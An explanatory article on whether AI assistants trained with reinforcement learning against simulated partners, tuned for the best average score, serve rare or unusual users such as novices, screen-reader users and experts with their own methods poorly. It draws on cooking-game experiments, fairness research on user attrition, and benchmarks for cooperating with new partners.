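# Do AI collaborators trained on average simulated partners fail unusual humans?

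## Simulated partners, average partners and unusual users

An AI assistant, in the broad sense, is a system that works with a person on a shared task, such as a chatbot that helps someone write a letter, a robot arm that helps someone eat, or a computer-controlled teammate in a video game. Developers often build such systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Learning to work with people this way takes a great deal of practice, so many projects have the assistant practise with a program, called a simulated partner, instead of a person. The people who work with the assistant after training are its users.

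Training usually aims for the best average result over the simulated partners. An assistant could score well on that average and still serve people badly if they resemble few or none of those partners, such as a beginner, a disabled person with her own way of working a computer, or an expert with odd habits. Whether it does depends partly on what "average" and "unusual" mean, and both words can mean several things.

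### Why developers simulate people

Researchers train agents with simulated partners mainly because of cost. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, a Meta project on training conversational agents, describe interactions with people as costly to collect, difficult to reproduce and hard to scale. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained each of their agents on a cooking game for a billion steps, while the human play they recorded for comparison came to 60,000 steps. Simulation is also safer, as Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, because a half-trained assistant does less harm if it makes its mistakes with a program instead of a person.

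Old recordings of people would be even cheaper than simulated partners, but they cannot react. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that watch someone cook through a camera and offer advice. A simulated cook can take or ignore the advice, which changes the rest of the task, whereas a cook in a replayed video makes the same mistake whether the advice was good, bad or absent.

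A simulated partner can be useful without exactly matching any real person. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that practised on simulated users and kept useful habits when working with real ones. The real users answered fewer questions than before, which the simulation's simple model of impatience did not account for.

### The training loop

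The training program repeatedly draws a simulated partner, has the assistant and the partner work through a task, scores the result, and adjusts the assistant so that behavior that led to high scores becomes more likely.

In the simplest version that Suh and colleagues tried, the partner is always the same language model and only its goal varies. The program draws each goal, such as making a text more concise, from a log of real conversations. Only the partner is told the goal, so the assistant has to work it out from the messages, as it would with a person. Each side sends at most five messages. Two other language models, which know the goal, then read the whole conversation and each give a mark from 0 to 10. The score is the mean of the two marks. A reinforcement-learning algorithm uses it to adjust the assistant's parameters, and the cycle repeats until the average score levels off.

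The partner usually stays fixed throughout training. Strouse and colleagues freeze their partners so that the assistant has to adapt to them and cannot wait for them to adapt to it. The choice of partner also determines what behavior the assistant encounters. If no partner ever changes a request partway through, the assistant gets no practice with people who do.

The set of partners, together with the probability of drawing each one, is the partner population. Write p(h) for the probability of drawing partner h, and V(a, h) for the mean score that assistant a gets with that partner. Training then looks for the assistant with the highest value of

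J(a) = Σ p(h) × V(a, h),

where the sum runs over every partner in the population. This is the average objective. Phan and colleagues state theirs as an expected reward over tasks and over the conversations that a single frozen simulator produces, which is the same idea with one partner and many tasks.

### A shared kitchen

Much of the research on this subject uses a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. A player can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

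Because the players share points, one player's mistake lowers the score for both. The kitchens make mistakes likely. In the Coordination Ring, for example, the players travel around a loop and collide unless they both go in the same direction.

### Four kinds of simulated partner

The easiest partner to obtain is a copy of the assistant itself. Training with a copy is called self-play, and it needs no human data. But two copies can develop private signals. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code that no human partner would immediately understand.

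In behaviour cloning, researchers record people doing a task, then train a model to predict what a person does next in each situation. The model then plays the person's part. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of online workers and kept between 12 and 17 games for each of five kitchens. They used half the games to build a training partner and the other half to build a separate model that stands in for a person during testing. Each model assigns a probability to each of the six actions based only on the current state of the kitchen, not on earlier moves. The models sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

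Some researchers generate many simulated partners instead of using one. Strouse and colleagues made 96 by training 32 agents through self-play and saving each one untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. The agents differed only in the random numbers they started from, which led to different habits, and the three stages stand in for levels of skill. Other researchers vary what the partner wants. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses cooks with nine adjustable preferences, including a liking or dislike for putting food on plates. Knott, Carroll and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), wrote planning programs by hand with settings for traits such as slowness, foresight and willingness to give way.

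In conversation, the simulated partner is usually a language model that writes the user's messages, called a user simulator. Suh and colleagues compare several: a model with a plain instruction to play a user, the same model with a randomly drawn personality note such as "Be Impatient", and a model they trained further on messages from real people. Zheng and colleagues give their simulated users one of three levels on each of four traits (skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance of interruption), which allows 81 combinations. They tell the assistant the user's speed and tolerance of interruption but leave it to infer skill and trust. Phan and colleagues note that language models playing users tend to be more cooperative and less varied than real users.

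### Three meanings of "average partner"

An "average partner" can mean a single model fitted to everybody's data, such as Carroll and colleagues' cloned player. Researchers usually pool data because they have too little of it. Knott and colleagues considered building a separate model for each recorded player but could not get enough play from any one person. Because the averaging happens inside the partner before the assistant starts training, changing how often the assistant trains with that partner cannot undo it.

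They may instead mean a generated population from which the program draws every partner with equal probability. Strouse and colleagues do this with their 96 partners, and *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) does it with 16. The mix then depends on which partners the designer includes, and it may look nothing like the public. A third of Strouse and colleagues' partners are untrained networks, so their assistant spends roughly a third of its practice with partners that have learned nothing about cooking, though hardly any real player is that bad. Uniform sampling can therefore give an uncommon type of player a far larger or far smaller share of the training than its share of the public.

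In the remaining sense, which is closest to ordinary speech, each kind of partner is as common in the simulated population as that kind of user is in real life. Building such a population requires knowing the real proportions. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) is about simulated societies, but its method would also work for training assistants. It selects invented characters so that their answers to a personality questionnaire have the same spread as real people's answers, first with a coarse statistical selection and then with finer matching. Because such a population reproduces the real proportions, people who are rare in life are also rare in training.

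### How a pooled model can describe nobody

Suppose half of all players in the ring-shaped kitchen always circle clockwise and the other half always anticlockwise, and we fit one model without memory to all of them. Where the state of the kitchen gives no clue to a player's habit, the model correctly learns that people go clockwise half the time, so it chooses either direction with equal probability. Over ten such decisions, the chance that it keeps to one direction is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2 per cent, whereas every player in the data always does.

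Suppose the assistant earns a point each time it picks the same direction as its partner, and they choose ten times a game. With the coin-tossing partner, every strategy earns five points on average, so training doesn't favor an assistant that watches its partner over one that always goes clockwise. With real players, the assistant that watches guesses once and then follows, which earns it 9.5 points on average with either kind of player. The clockwise assistant earns ten points with half the players and none with the rest, for an average of five.

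If the assistant had trained with two partners, one with each habit, watching its partner would have been rewarded during training too, provided the assistant could remember what it saw. Knott and colleagues gave their agents a memory so that each agent could learn within a game which type of partner it had.

Models that predict a movement as a quantity, rather than choosing one from a list, can fail more crudely. *Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022) used two hundred demonstrations of a point travelling past a block, with two main routes, a left turn and a right turn. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average of the two turns, a movement no demonstrator had made.

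The two-habit kitchen is only an illustration. In Carroll and colleagues' games, people had no fixed preference for one direction, and the cloned model could see which way a player was facing, which often shows where a moving player is heading. But steady habits seem to be common elsewhere. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) cite psychological evidence that people tend to do the same thing in the same situation. Their example is a commuter who takes a slower route to work four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality, a standard model of human choice, makes better options more probable and treats each choice as independent of the last, so it still predicts the fast route on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole habits and update them after each observation, so their model predicts the slow route after seeing it taken for four days.

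Pooled data can therefore support a good model if the model tracks history and keeps different ways of acting separate. Shafiullah and colleagues' own model sorts actions into clusters and uses recent observations. It pushed two blocks into two target squares in 71 per cent of trials, compared with none for the squared-error model. However, *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth generative model cannot give much probability to many well-separated actions without also producing some in between.

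### What makes a user unusual

A user is unusual here relative to the population of simulated partners. This can differ from how odd they seem to other people, since someone who seems ordinary may behave like none of the simulated partners and an eccentric person may happen to match one. It helps to ask separately where the person stands in that population and how they differ from it.

Partners who behave like an unusual user may be rare in the assistant's training, or there may be none. The user may differ in ability (how well or how fast she does the task), goals (what she wants out of it), conventions (which of several workable methods she follows) or language (how she phrases her requests). Her behaviour may also change over time.

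| Difference | Example | One way to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | A cook who is slow and makes errors | Strouse and colleagues save partners at three stages of training |
| Goals | A cook who wants to do all the plating | *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives partners adjustable preferences |
| Conventions | A cook who always circles anticlockwise | Strouse and colleagues start each partner from different random numbers |
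| Language | A user who writes in curt fragments | Suh and colleagues train a simulator on messages from real people |
| Change over time | A cook who learns the assistant's habits during a game | Carroll and colleagues propose partner models with memory; their own partner does not adapt |

Some people vary from one occasion to the next without much pattern, perhaps because of fatigue or an illness with good and bad days, while others change in one direction as they learn. Erratic users are probably the exception. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that the ratio of variation within individual real users to variation between them is about 0.29. For users simulated by language models, the ratio is 0.7 or more, so the simulated users are much harder to tell apart.

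Novices show that users can be missing from training for reasons other than rarity. Everyone is a novice at first, so a population weighted by real numbers would give them a large share. Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone. This is sensible if the aim is a competent partner, but it removes the weakest players from the data. Strouse and colleagues do include unskilled partners, but an untrained network differs from a human beginner. A person playing for the first time may press the wrong key while fetching a dish, but she already knows that soup goes in one, which the network has not learned.

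Neither of these partners improves during a game, but people do. Carroll and colleagues saw players learn to anticipate the agent's routines and step out of its way. A player may need quite different help in her tenth minute than in her first.

A blind woman who works quickly with a screen reader (software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille) might have the usual goals and high ability but different conventions. She moves by keyboard from one heading to the next, and an instruction to press the blue button at the top right is little use to her. A designer who represented disability as low skill would misrepresent her. Some of Zheng and colleagues' simulated users change phone settings, and these vary in skill, trust, haste and tolerance of interruptions. None of these four traits concerns how a user perceives the screen, so none of their 81 combinations describes her.

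Adding one "screen-reader user" to the population would repeat the pooling problem on a smaller scale, since a person blind from birth and a person who lost her sight last year may work in very different ways. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with characters played by a language model. They interviewed ten caregivers and professionals and concluded that designers need to involve people with Down syndrome, or those close to them, to capture how varied their lives are.

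The expert with a private method is also capable and wants what everyone else wants. In the cooking game, she might set out onions along a counter before any pot is free, and an assistant that carried them off to help would undo her work. She is consistent, so an assistant with a memory could in principle learn her method by watching. But someone designing a training population would include that method only by luck. Matching the population to the real proportions of users would not help much either, because each private method belongs to a single person, even if many people have one. Knott and colleagues make the related point that realistic tasks have a long tail of odd cases, which a trial of reasonable size will probably miss but which are much more likely to turn up once there are many users.

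### Weighting and coverage

The average objective can fail to account for a user in two ways. If the population includes a partner like her but gives it a small p(h), results with that partner barely change the total, which is a weighting problem. If the population includes no such partner, her results never enter the sum, which is a coverage problem.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect conversational behaviours that a user simulator shows too rarely or not at all. The researchers take 5,000 real conversations on coding and 5,000 on writing, have a simulator pursue the same goals, and use a language model to describe how each user behaved. They then sort the descriptions into 500 clusters. Their measure of missed behaviour is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum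 of P(c) × log(P(c)/Q(c)) over all clusters, where P(c) is the share of real users in cluster c and Q(c) is the share of simulated users. It rises when the simulator shows too little of some behaviour and rises further when it shows none, so a high figure alone does not distinguish between the two problems.

*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) also measures coverage separately, as the percentage of real clusters that contain at least one simulated user. This test is lenient because a cluster with fifty real users and one simulated user passes, even though an assistant trained on that simulated population would seldom meet that type of user. Both measures also depend on whose conversations were recorded. Mehri and colleagues use English-language conversations from a public log, so a person who writes only in Portuguese cannot be counted as missing from the simulation.

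The remedy depends on whether the simulated partners include the unusual user's type. If they do, the designer can sample that type more often, or change the objective so that the worst-served partners count for most, though this may not be enough. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies simulated users who lack information that the score depends on, and none of its training schedules served them better than training with well-informed users did. If the type is missing, reweighting cannot help, so the designer has to add partners or build an assistant that infers from a person's behaviour how to help them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that added partners need not be individually accurate, as long as together they cover the range of what people do.

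## The argument that average training neglects rare users

Changing how often the assistant meets each simulated partner makes sense only if the average objective harms users whose type is in the population but rare. The case for thinking so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rare types of user carry little weight in the average.
2. The best way to help them differs from the best way to help everyone else.
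3. The assistant cannot tell early or cheaply which type it is working with.
4. So the policy with the best average gives up its results with rare users.

A policy is the assistant's complete rule for choosing what to do, including when to ask a question or watch before acting.

### Three policies for two types of user

Suppose 95 per cent of the partner population are common users and the other 5 per cent are rare. A fixed policy treats everybody as a common user. A cautious policy works more slowly, in a way nearly anyone can follow. A third policy asks a question first and then helps each person in the way that suits them.

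| Policy | Score with common users | Score with rare users | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Cautious | 6 | 8 | 6.1 |
| Ask first | 9 | 7 | 8.9 |

The fixed policy has the highest mean, although rare users get nothing from it. The cautious policy gives each common user four points fewer, and common users outnumber rare users nineteen to one. Asking comes closer to the fixed policy's mean. If q is the rare users' share, the fixed policy averages 10 − 10q and asking averages 9 − 2q, so asking has the higher mean only when q is above 12.5 per cent.

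Now suppose the assistant knew from the start which kind of user it was working with, perhaps from a setting the user had already chosen. A single policy could then score 10 with common users and 8 with rare ones. Its mean would be 9.9, so average training would favour it over the fixed policy without giving rare users extra weight.

The question in the table costs one point with everyone, which is why asking scores 9 and 7 instead of 10 and 8. More generally, if a question costs c points with everyone and the answer is worth g points to a rare user, asking raises the average when

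c < q × g.

Here g is 8, so if 5 per cent of users are rare, the question is worth asking only if it loses less than 0.4 points. If 1 per cent are rare, a question that loses 0.05 points is still worth asking, but if 10 per cent are rare, a question that loses a full point is not. Average training could therefore serve a tiny group well and a larger one badly, depending on how many points are lost in recognising each.

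### How much a small group counts

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) is about systems such as speech recognisers, which developers usually train to minimise average error. Groups such as non-native speakers contribute less to that average, and the systems tend to make more errors for them.

In one of their examples, a small minority has no influence on the system's choice. Nine tenths of the users sit near −1 on a line and one tenth near 1. The system has to choose a single number, and its error with each user is the distance between that number and the user. The number with the lowest average error is about −1, the same as it would be without the minority. If the error were the squared distance, the best number would be about −0.8, so a minority's influence also depends on how the developer measures error.

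An average can protect rare users when a policy harms them badly, but only if the score registers the harm. If the fixed policy scored −20 points with rare users instead of 0, its mean would fall to 8.5, and asking would score higher even if only 5 per cent of users were rare. But if neither of the models that score conversations for Suh and colleagues detects that an answer was useless to someone with a screen reader, that person's loss doesn't enter the average.

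Sampling simulated partners uniformly can raise a rare type's share of the training. But *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025), which studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, points out that training on a uniform mix optimises performance only for that mix. Uniform sampling therefore changes which users are rare, but it does not stop training from neglecting rare users.

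### Whether rare users need different help

Research on teaching supports the claim that different people need different help. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes how the better of two teaching methods can become the worse one as learners gain knowledge of a topic. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Learners who knew little about a subject learned more with a lot of support, by about half a standard deviation, while those who knew a lot learned more with less support. These studies tested instruction, not AI assistants, but deciding how much an assistant should explain is much the same problem.

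People who behave differently do not always need different help, though. Knott and colleagues wrote tests for the cooking game in which the partner stands still or acts at random, and the assistant has to take over the partner's jobs. A hand-written planner with almost no memory passed 75 per cent of these tests, although the researchers had expected an assistant to need memory to recognise such a partner. The agents trained by reinforcement learning had memory but passed fewer. Apparently, continuing to cook is a good response to several kinds of partner.

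The conflict can also come from the assistant's limits. In another of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a program must separate two classes of points with a straight line. One line works well for both groups of users, but the best line for one group does no better than chance on the other. The groups occupy different regions, so a program that could draw a curve could suit both. Large neural networks can draw such curves, so when they serve one type of user at the expense of another, it is more likely because they can't distinguish the two.

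The premise does hold for the expert cook who keeps her onions along the counter, because carrying them off would help many other cooks but not her.

### What it costs to find out

Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, imagine a hospital robot that fetches tools for a physician. The physician would rather not be interrupted but may be willing to answer an occasional question. In their model, a question uses up a turn for both the robot and its teammate. Asking can be worthwhile only while the robot cannot yet tell apart two of the teammate's possible goals and would act differently for each.

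A grid example illustrates this. An agent has to go to whichever of two goals its teammate does not, and it can learn the teammate's goal by watching it move for at most five steps. From one starting square, the agent has to commit at step four, so asking can help at steps four and five. From another, it doesn't have to commit until step seven, when it already knows the teammate's goal from watching.

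Watching a teammate to identify its policy can be slow, however. The same researchers measure the average number of steps before the teammate makes a move that only one of two policies would produce. This number can depend on which policy the teammate is following. A teammate who starts in one corner of the grid and walks to the nearer goal does not rule out the farther one until the ninth step, while one walking to the farther goal rules out the nearer one after 4.33 steps on average. A rare user could similarly look like a common one for a long time. This measure waits for certainty, so an assistant that weighed probabilities would form a reasonable guess sooner.

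The most serious objection to the argument is that average training already rewards an assistant for learning who its partner is. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the theory. If the assistant's beliefs about its partner's hidden type are treated as part of its situation, an action that sharpens those beliefs gets credit for the better decisions that follow, without a separate bonus for curiosity. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) adds that an optimal decision maker cannot do worse by gaining information, so identifying the partner never lowers the best achievable average reward if doing so sacrifices no reward.

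There is experimental support too. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to play the cooking game for average reward alone. Their simulated partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agents could tell their partners which job to do. When paired with partners whose combinations of speeds were new to them, these agents scored higher than agents without memory and agents trained with a single partner. They also tended to give each partner the job it did faster. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

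But recognising partners was easy and useful in those kitchens. Partners who were quicker at preparing ingredients and partners who were quicker at serving were equally common, and the agent could watch them while it worked. When the researchers took away the agent's control over the partner's job, its memory held much less information about the partner's speeds, even less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. This suggests that average training teaches an assistant to recognise people only to the extent that doing so raises its average score.

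An agent can also learn when information isn't worth gathering. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a language model that had to choose among 14 options and could inspect each one by giving up points. Before training, it inspected all 14, lost 134 points and finished with a net score of −40.71. After training, it inspected only eight, lost 27 points, chose the same option and finished with 66.29. Stopping early was sensible here, but the same habit would lead an assistant to skip a question that only one user in twenty needs.

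The assistant can pick up many clues without asking, but they are unreliable. Suppose that 60 per cent of rare users do something telling in the first few seconds and 5 per cent of common users happen to do the same. After seeing this sign, the assistant should put the chance of a rare user at about 39 per cent, well above the 12.5 per cent at which asking becomes worthwhile. The best policy is to ask the people who give the sign and treat the rest as common users, which gives a mean of about 9.66 points. Rare users now average 4.2 points instead of 0. Those who gave the sign get 7, but the assistant still fails those who seemed ordinary at first, and they get 0.

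### From the best policy to the trained one

The conclusion concerns the policy with the best average, which training may not find. Rare users can therefore be served badly even when asking the question would raise the average. Suppose they make up 20 per cent of the population. The fixed policy then averages 8 and asking averages 8.6, but an assistant that asks before it has learned to use the answer averages only 7. Because early attempts at asking lower its score, training may discourage asking before it becomes useful. This should matter less if the assistant is built on a language model that can already use the answer.

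Someone could also accept the conclusion and still defend the fixed policy by arguing that it does the most good in total. Hashimoto and colleagues take their standard from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare, and they acknowledge his critics' objection that this standard is extremely risk-averse. People can accept the argument's prediction about who will do badly under average training and still disagree about whether that outcome is unfair.

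### Users missing from the population

None of this applies to a user whose type is missing from the population, because her share q is zero. How well she does depends on how the assistant's habits with other partners generalise to her. She might do well because her methods resemble another partner's, or because other partners gave the assistant a reason to ask questions. She might also do badly for reasons that no training score could have revealed.

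Villin and colleagues show what would be needed for a guarantee. Suppose that, in every situation, a new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than ε in total. The assistant's scores with the two partners then differ by less than

ε × T² × r / 2,

where T is the number of steps in the task and r is the largest reward available in one step. The formula is reassuring for short tasks and almost useless for long ones. In a 400-step cooking game with 20 points for a delivery, even a tiny ε of 0.01 allows a difference of 16,000 points, though a player who somehow delivered soup at every step would earn only 8,000. A new partner may well get a much better result than the formula guarantees, but only a test with that partner, or someone like her, would show it.

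### When badly served users leave

So far the mix of users has stayed the same. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider what happens when people can stop using a system and its developer retrains it on data from those who remain. In each round, the expected number of users in a group is

N(next) = N × s + b,

where s is the fraction who stay and b is the number of newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the group's error rises. A badly served group therefore shrinks as a share of the data, the next version of the system fits it less well, and more of its members leave.

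A group can become rare even if both groups start out equal. In the straight-line example, each group begins with 1,000 users and the line suits both. By chance, one group loses slightly more users, and the next line tilts a little towards the other. After 500 rounds, the smaller group supplies almost none of the data. The researchers prove that an even split is unstable whenever improving the result for one group worsens it enough for the other. How much is enough depends on how readily people leave.

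The three-policy example shows how this could lock in a bad result. Suppose that 95 common and 5 rare users arrive each month, and that the fraction who stay rises evenly from 50 per cent at a score of 0 to 90 per cent at a score of 10. Under the fixed policy, the totals settle at 950 common users and 10 rare ones, so rare users fall from 5 per cent of newcomers to about 1 per cent of all users. Now suppose the developer has a better question that lowers the score by only 0.2 points, so that asking it is worthwhile when rare users exceed 2.5 per cent of the total. A developer who had asked it from the beginning would have kept enough rare users, about 2.9 per cent, to make asking worthwhile in every later round. A developer who launched with the fixed policy would look at the current users and conclude that the question was not worth adding.

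For an assistant trained with simulated partners, this feedback loop can occur only if the developer keeps updating the simulation from the records of current users. A developer who repeatedly drew simulated users' goals from fresh conversation logs, using Suh and colleagues' method, would run this risk. A simulated population that a designer wrote by hand does not shrink when real users leave, although it may have omitted those users from the start.

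Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) later clarified the conditions for the loop in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. They prove that once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling if the growing group gets better treatment each time and people stay or leave according to how the system treats them. Common fairness rules may not prevent this. Equalising approval rates, for example, may do little if people are leaving because of errors.

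Competition between services helps in some respects. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies users who can move between several services. As users move to services with lower error and services retrain on whoever they have, the total error over all users never rises. But a very small group can still do arbitrarily badly, and when the researchers added services to a simulated market, error rose for some groups.

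People may also stay with a service out of habit. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, prove that when users choose by habit at least half the time, a service can settle on a model that is excellent for its own users but arbitrarily poor for the whole population, even though a good general model exists. The service cannot learn about people who never use it. The researchers propose having it also learn from rival services' answers, which works if enough of the rivals are good.

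How often people leave is less certain. Hashimoto and colleagues asked 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets in one of two dialects using an autocomplete system, then say whether they would keep using it. They simulated the later rounds from those answers because a live trial would have cost too much, so the study did not observe anyone leaving. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated platform where a newcomer replaces each person who leaves, and is more likely to come from whichever group is already larger. The simulation reached an uneven mix of groups, but not by amplifying an initial disadvantage.

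*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) provides evidence on real departures by drivers from an online platform. New drivers were more likely than established ones to become inactive, but new drivers from minorities were no more likely to than other new drivers. The study is about discrimination, not badly trained software, so it is only a reason not to assume that people who are treated worse will leave.

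They may instead use the system less. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes users who receive less relevant recommendations and engage less as a result, which also reduces their share of the data. Others may have no choice about using it. A hospital clerk whose employer requires her to use an assistant will still appear in its records even if it serves her badly. Her share of the data will hold steady, but if that share is 5 per cent and the question still lowers the score by a point, the fixed policy will still have the best average.

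## Evidence from cooperative games

Researchers can use games to test parts of this argument by pairing one agent with many partners and comparing the scores. The early experiments tested whether an agent that had practised only with other agents could work with people at all, rather than with unusual people in particular.

### Agents that had never met a person

By 2019, agents trained against other agents had done well against human experts at Go and several competitive video games. Carroll and colleagues built the shared kitchen to test whether this success would carry over to teamwork. They had reason to doubt that it would, because an agent that plans for competent play loses nothing when an opponent blunders but can lose a great deal when a teammate does. In one of their competitive examples, the agent plans for 3 points and gets 7 after the opponent's mistake. In the cooperative version,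 it plans for 8 points, but the person makes the wrong choice and the team gets 1.

The researchers compared agents trained through self-play, agents trained in groups of three that practised with one another, and agents trained with a cloned human player. In most kitchens, the third kind began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the work.

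Sixty online workers then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents that had trained with a clone scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Across all five, their lead over each alternative was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. The researchers suspect that people learned to get good results from the self-play agents, which a clone could not do.

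In a kitchen with two pots that both players could reach, the self-play agents used only the top one. People used both, so an agent would wait for a person to serve soup from the top pot while she was filling the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents moved as if traffic would flow one way during each part of the task. When a person came the other way, they kept colliding with her until she gave way. An agent that had trained with a clone also kept to the shorter path when taking a plate to a finished soup, but it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

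In self-play, an agent's only partner is itself, so its training leaves out almost every real person, even a cook who does something as ordinary as using the second pot. Training with a clone of human players fills much of that gap for typical players, but it leaves open how well the agent works with people who play differently from the clone.

Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games from their main results, including some with players who might have answered that question. In some of these games, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, and the researchers guessed that these players were trying to find out where it would break. With those games included, the clone-trained agents still significantly outperformed the group-trained ones, but their lead over the self-play agents fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).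 Excluding uncooperative players makes sense in a study of cooperation, but an assistant will have to cope with the many people who prod new software to see what it does.

### Tests for rare situations

To learn how their agents would cope with rare events, Knott and colleagues first tried having people play with them. The players differed so much that the researchers found it very hard to learn anything about the agents without a huge sample.

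Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent works well except with one person in a hundred, whose behaviour ruins the game. A trial with 60 people has a 55 per cent chance of including nobody like that. If each failure lowers the score by 100 points, the average falls by only one point. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, a trial would need about 25,000 players per agent to have a good chance of detecting that difference. At the same rate, an agent with a million users would fail about 10,000 of them.

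The researchers therefore borrowed a method from software engineering, where programmers list awkward inputs and check that a program handles each one. They looked for situations in the cooking game where a person with time to think would clearly see what the agent should do. They put agents into several versions of each situation and counted how often the agents did the right thing. The tests cover three kinds of difficulty.

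| What is difficult | Example | Most capable planner | Planner fitted to human play | Cloned player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | Someone has left a finished soup on a counter, and the agent should deliver it | 86% | 81% | 21% |
| The partner's present behaviour | A stubborn partner is carrying soup and the agent is in the way, so it should move | 95% | 74% | 45% |
| Behaviour that shows only over time | The partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent should take over its jobs | 75% | 53% | 29% |

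None of the agents that Knott and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent on the tests. A hand-written planner at its most capable settings passed most of them, so the tests were not impossibly hard.

The other two columns show how little an average can reveal. With 20 simulated partners, the cloned player earned an average reward of 71.8 and the planner fitted to human play earned 77.7, a modest difference. But when something was out of place in the kitchen, the planner did the right thing about four times as often.

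Once an agent has found a routine that earns points, it has little reason to explore, so it seldom encounters the kitchen in any other state. Some trained agents failed merely because there were irrelevant dishes on the counters. Knott and colleagues started practice games from moments in recorded human games so that agents encountered a wider range of situations. Test scores rose with few exceptions, but average reward stayed about the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. A developer choosing between the planner-trained agents by average reward would therefore have picked the less robust one.

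Greater variety among the training partners had mixed effects. Agents trained with 20 clones did better than agents trained with one, both on the tests and on average, but agents trained with 20 planners did no better than those trained with one, and often did worse. The planners differed from one another far more than the clones did, and the researchers suspect that the agents found it too difficult to learn to work with all of them.

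Knott and colleagues discarded test situations in which the right action was unclear. If the partner is empty-handed, for example, the agent might do well to fetch either a dish or an onion, depending on how the partner likes to play. The tests therefore cover partners who are stubborn, absent or erratic, but leave out much of what would matter to a capable person with her own method. They also include only difficulties that someone anticipated.

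### What newer benchmarks measure

Later researchers have built standard tests for agents that must work with strangers. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accounts for the fact that some partners make high scores impossible. For each simulated partner, it trains a second agent to work with that partner as well as it can, then divides the tested agent's score by the second agent's score. If the tested agent earns 60 points with a slow partner and the second agent earns 80, the tested agent gets 0.75. This ratio is a form of regret, and it avoids penalizing a good agent for having a slow partner.

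Wang and colleagues then combine the ratios by averaging only the middle half, dropping the lowest and highest quarters, which hides the worst results. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 with 16 partners and 0 with the other four. Its ordinary average would be 0.72, but its overall score is 0.9 because the middle half contains only 0.9s. The researchers also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, but in this example that wouldn't reveal the failures either. They chose this method for statistical reliability, and it does make comparisons between training methods steadier, but it is a poor choice for finding users who are badly served.

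The simulated partners are also less unusual than they could be. Wang and colleagues create them by giving one player extra rewards for certain events in the game. They limit how many events can earn extra rewards, partly to exclude unusual behaviour, and keep the ordinary reward for soup so that no partner sabotages the cooking. They then select partners who need different kinds of help. This is sensible because two partners can behave differently and still do best with the same teammate.

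The benchmark predicts which training methods work best with people overall. In two kitchens, its ranking of five methods had correlations of 0.90 and 1.00 with the ranking from human players, where 1 means the same order. Rankings from tests with cloned human players had correlations of 0.90 and 0.60. But a method can fail a few people completely without changing its place in the ranking.

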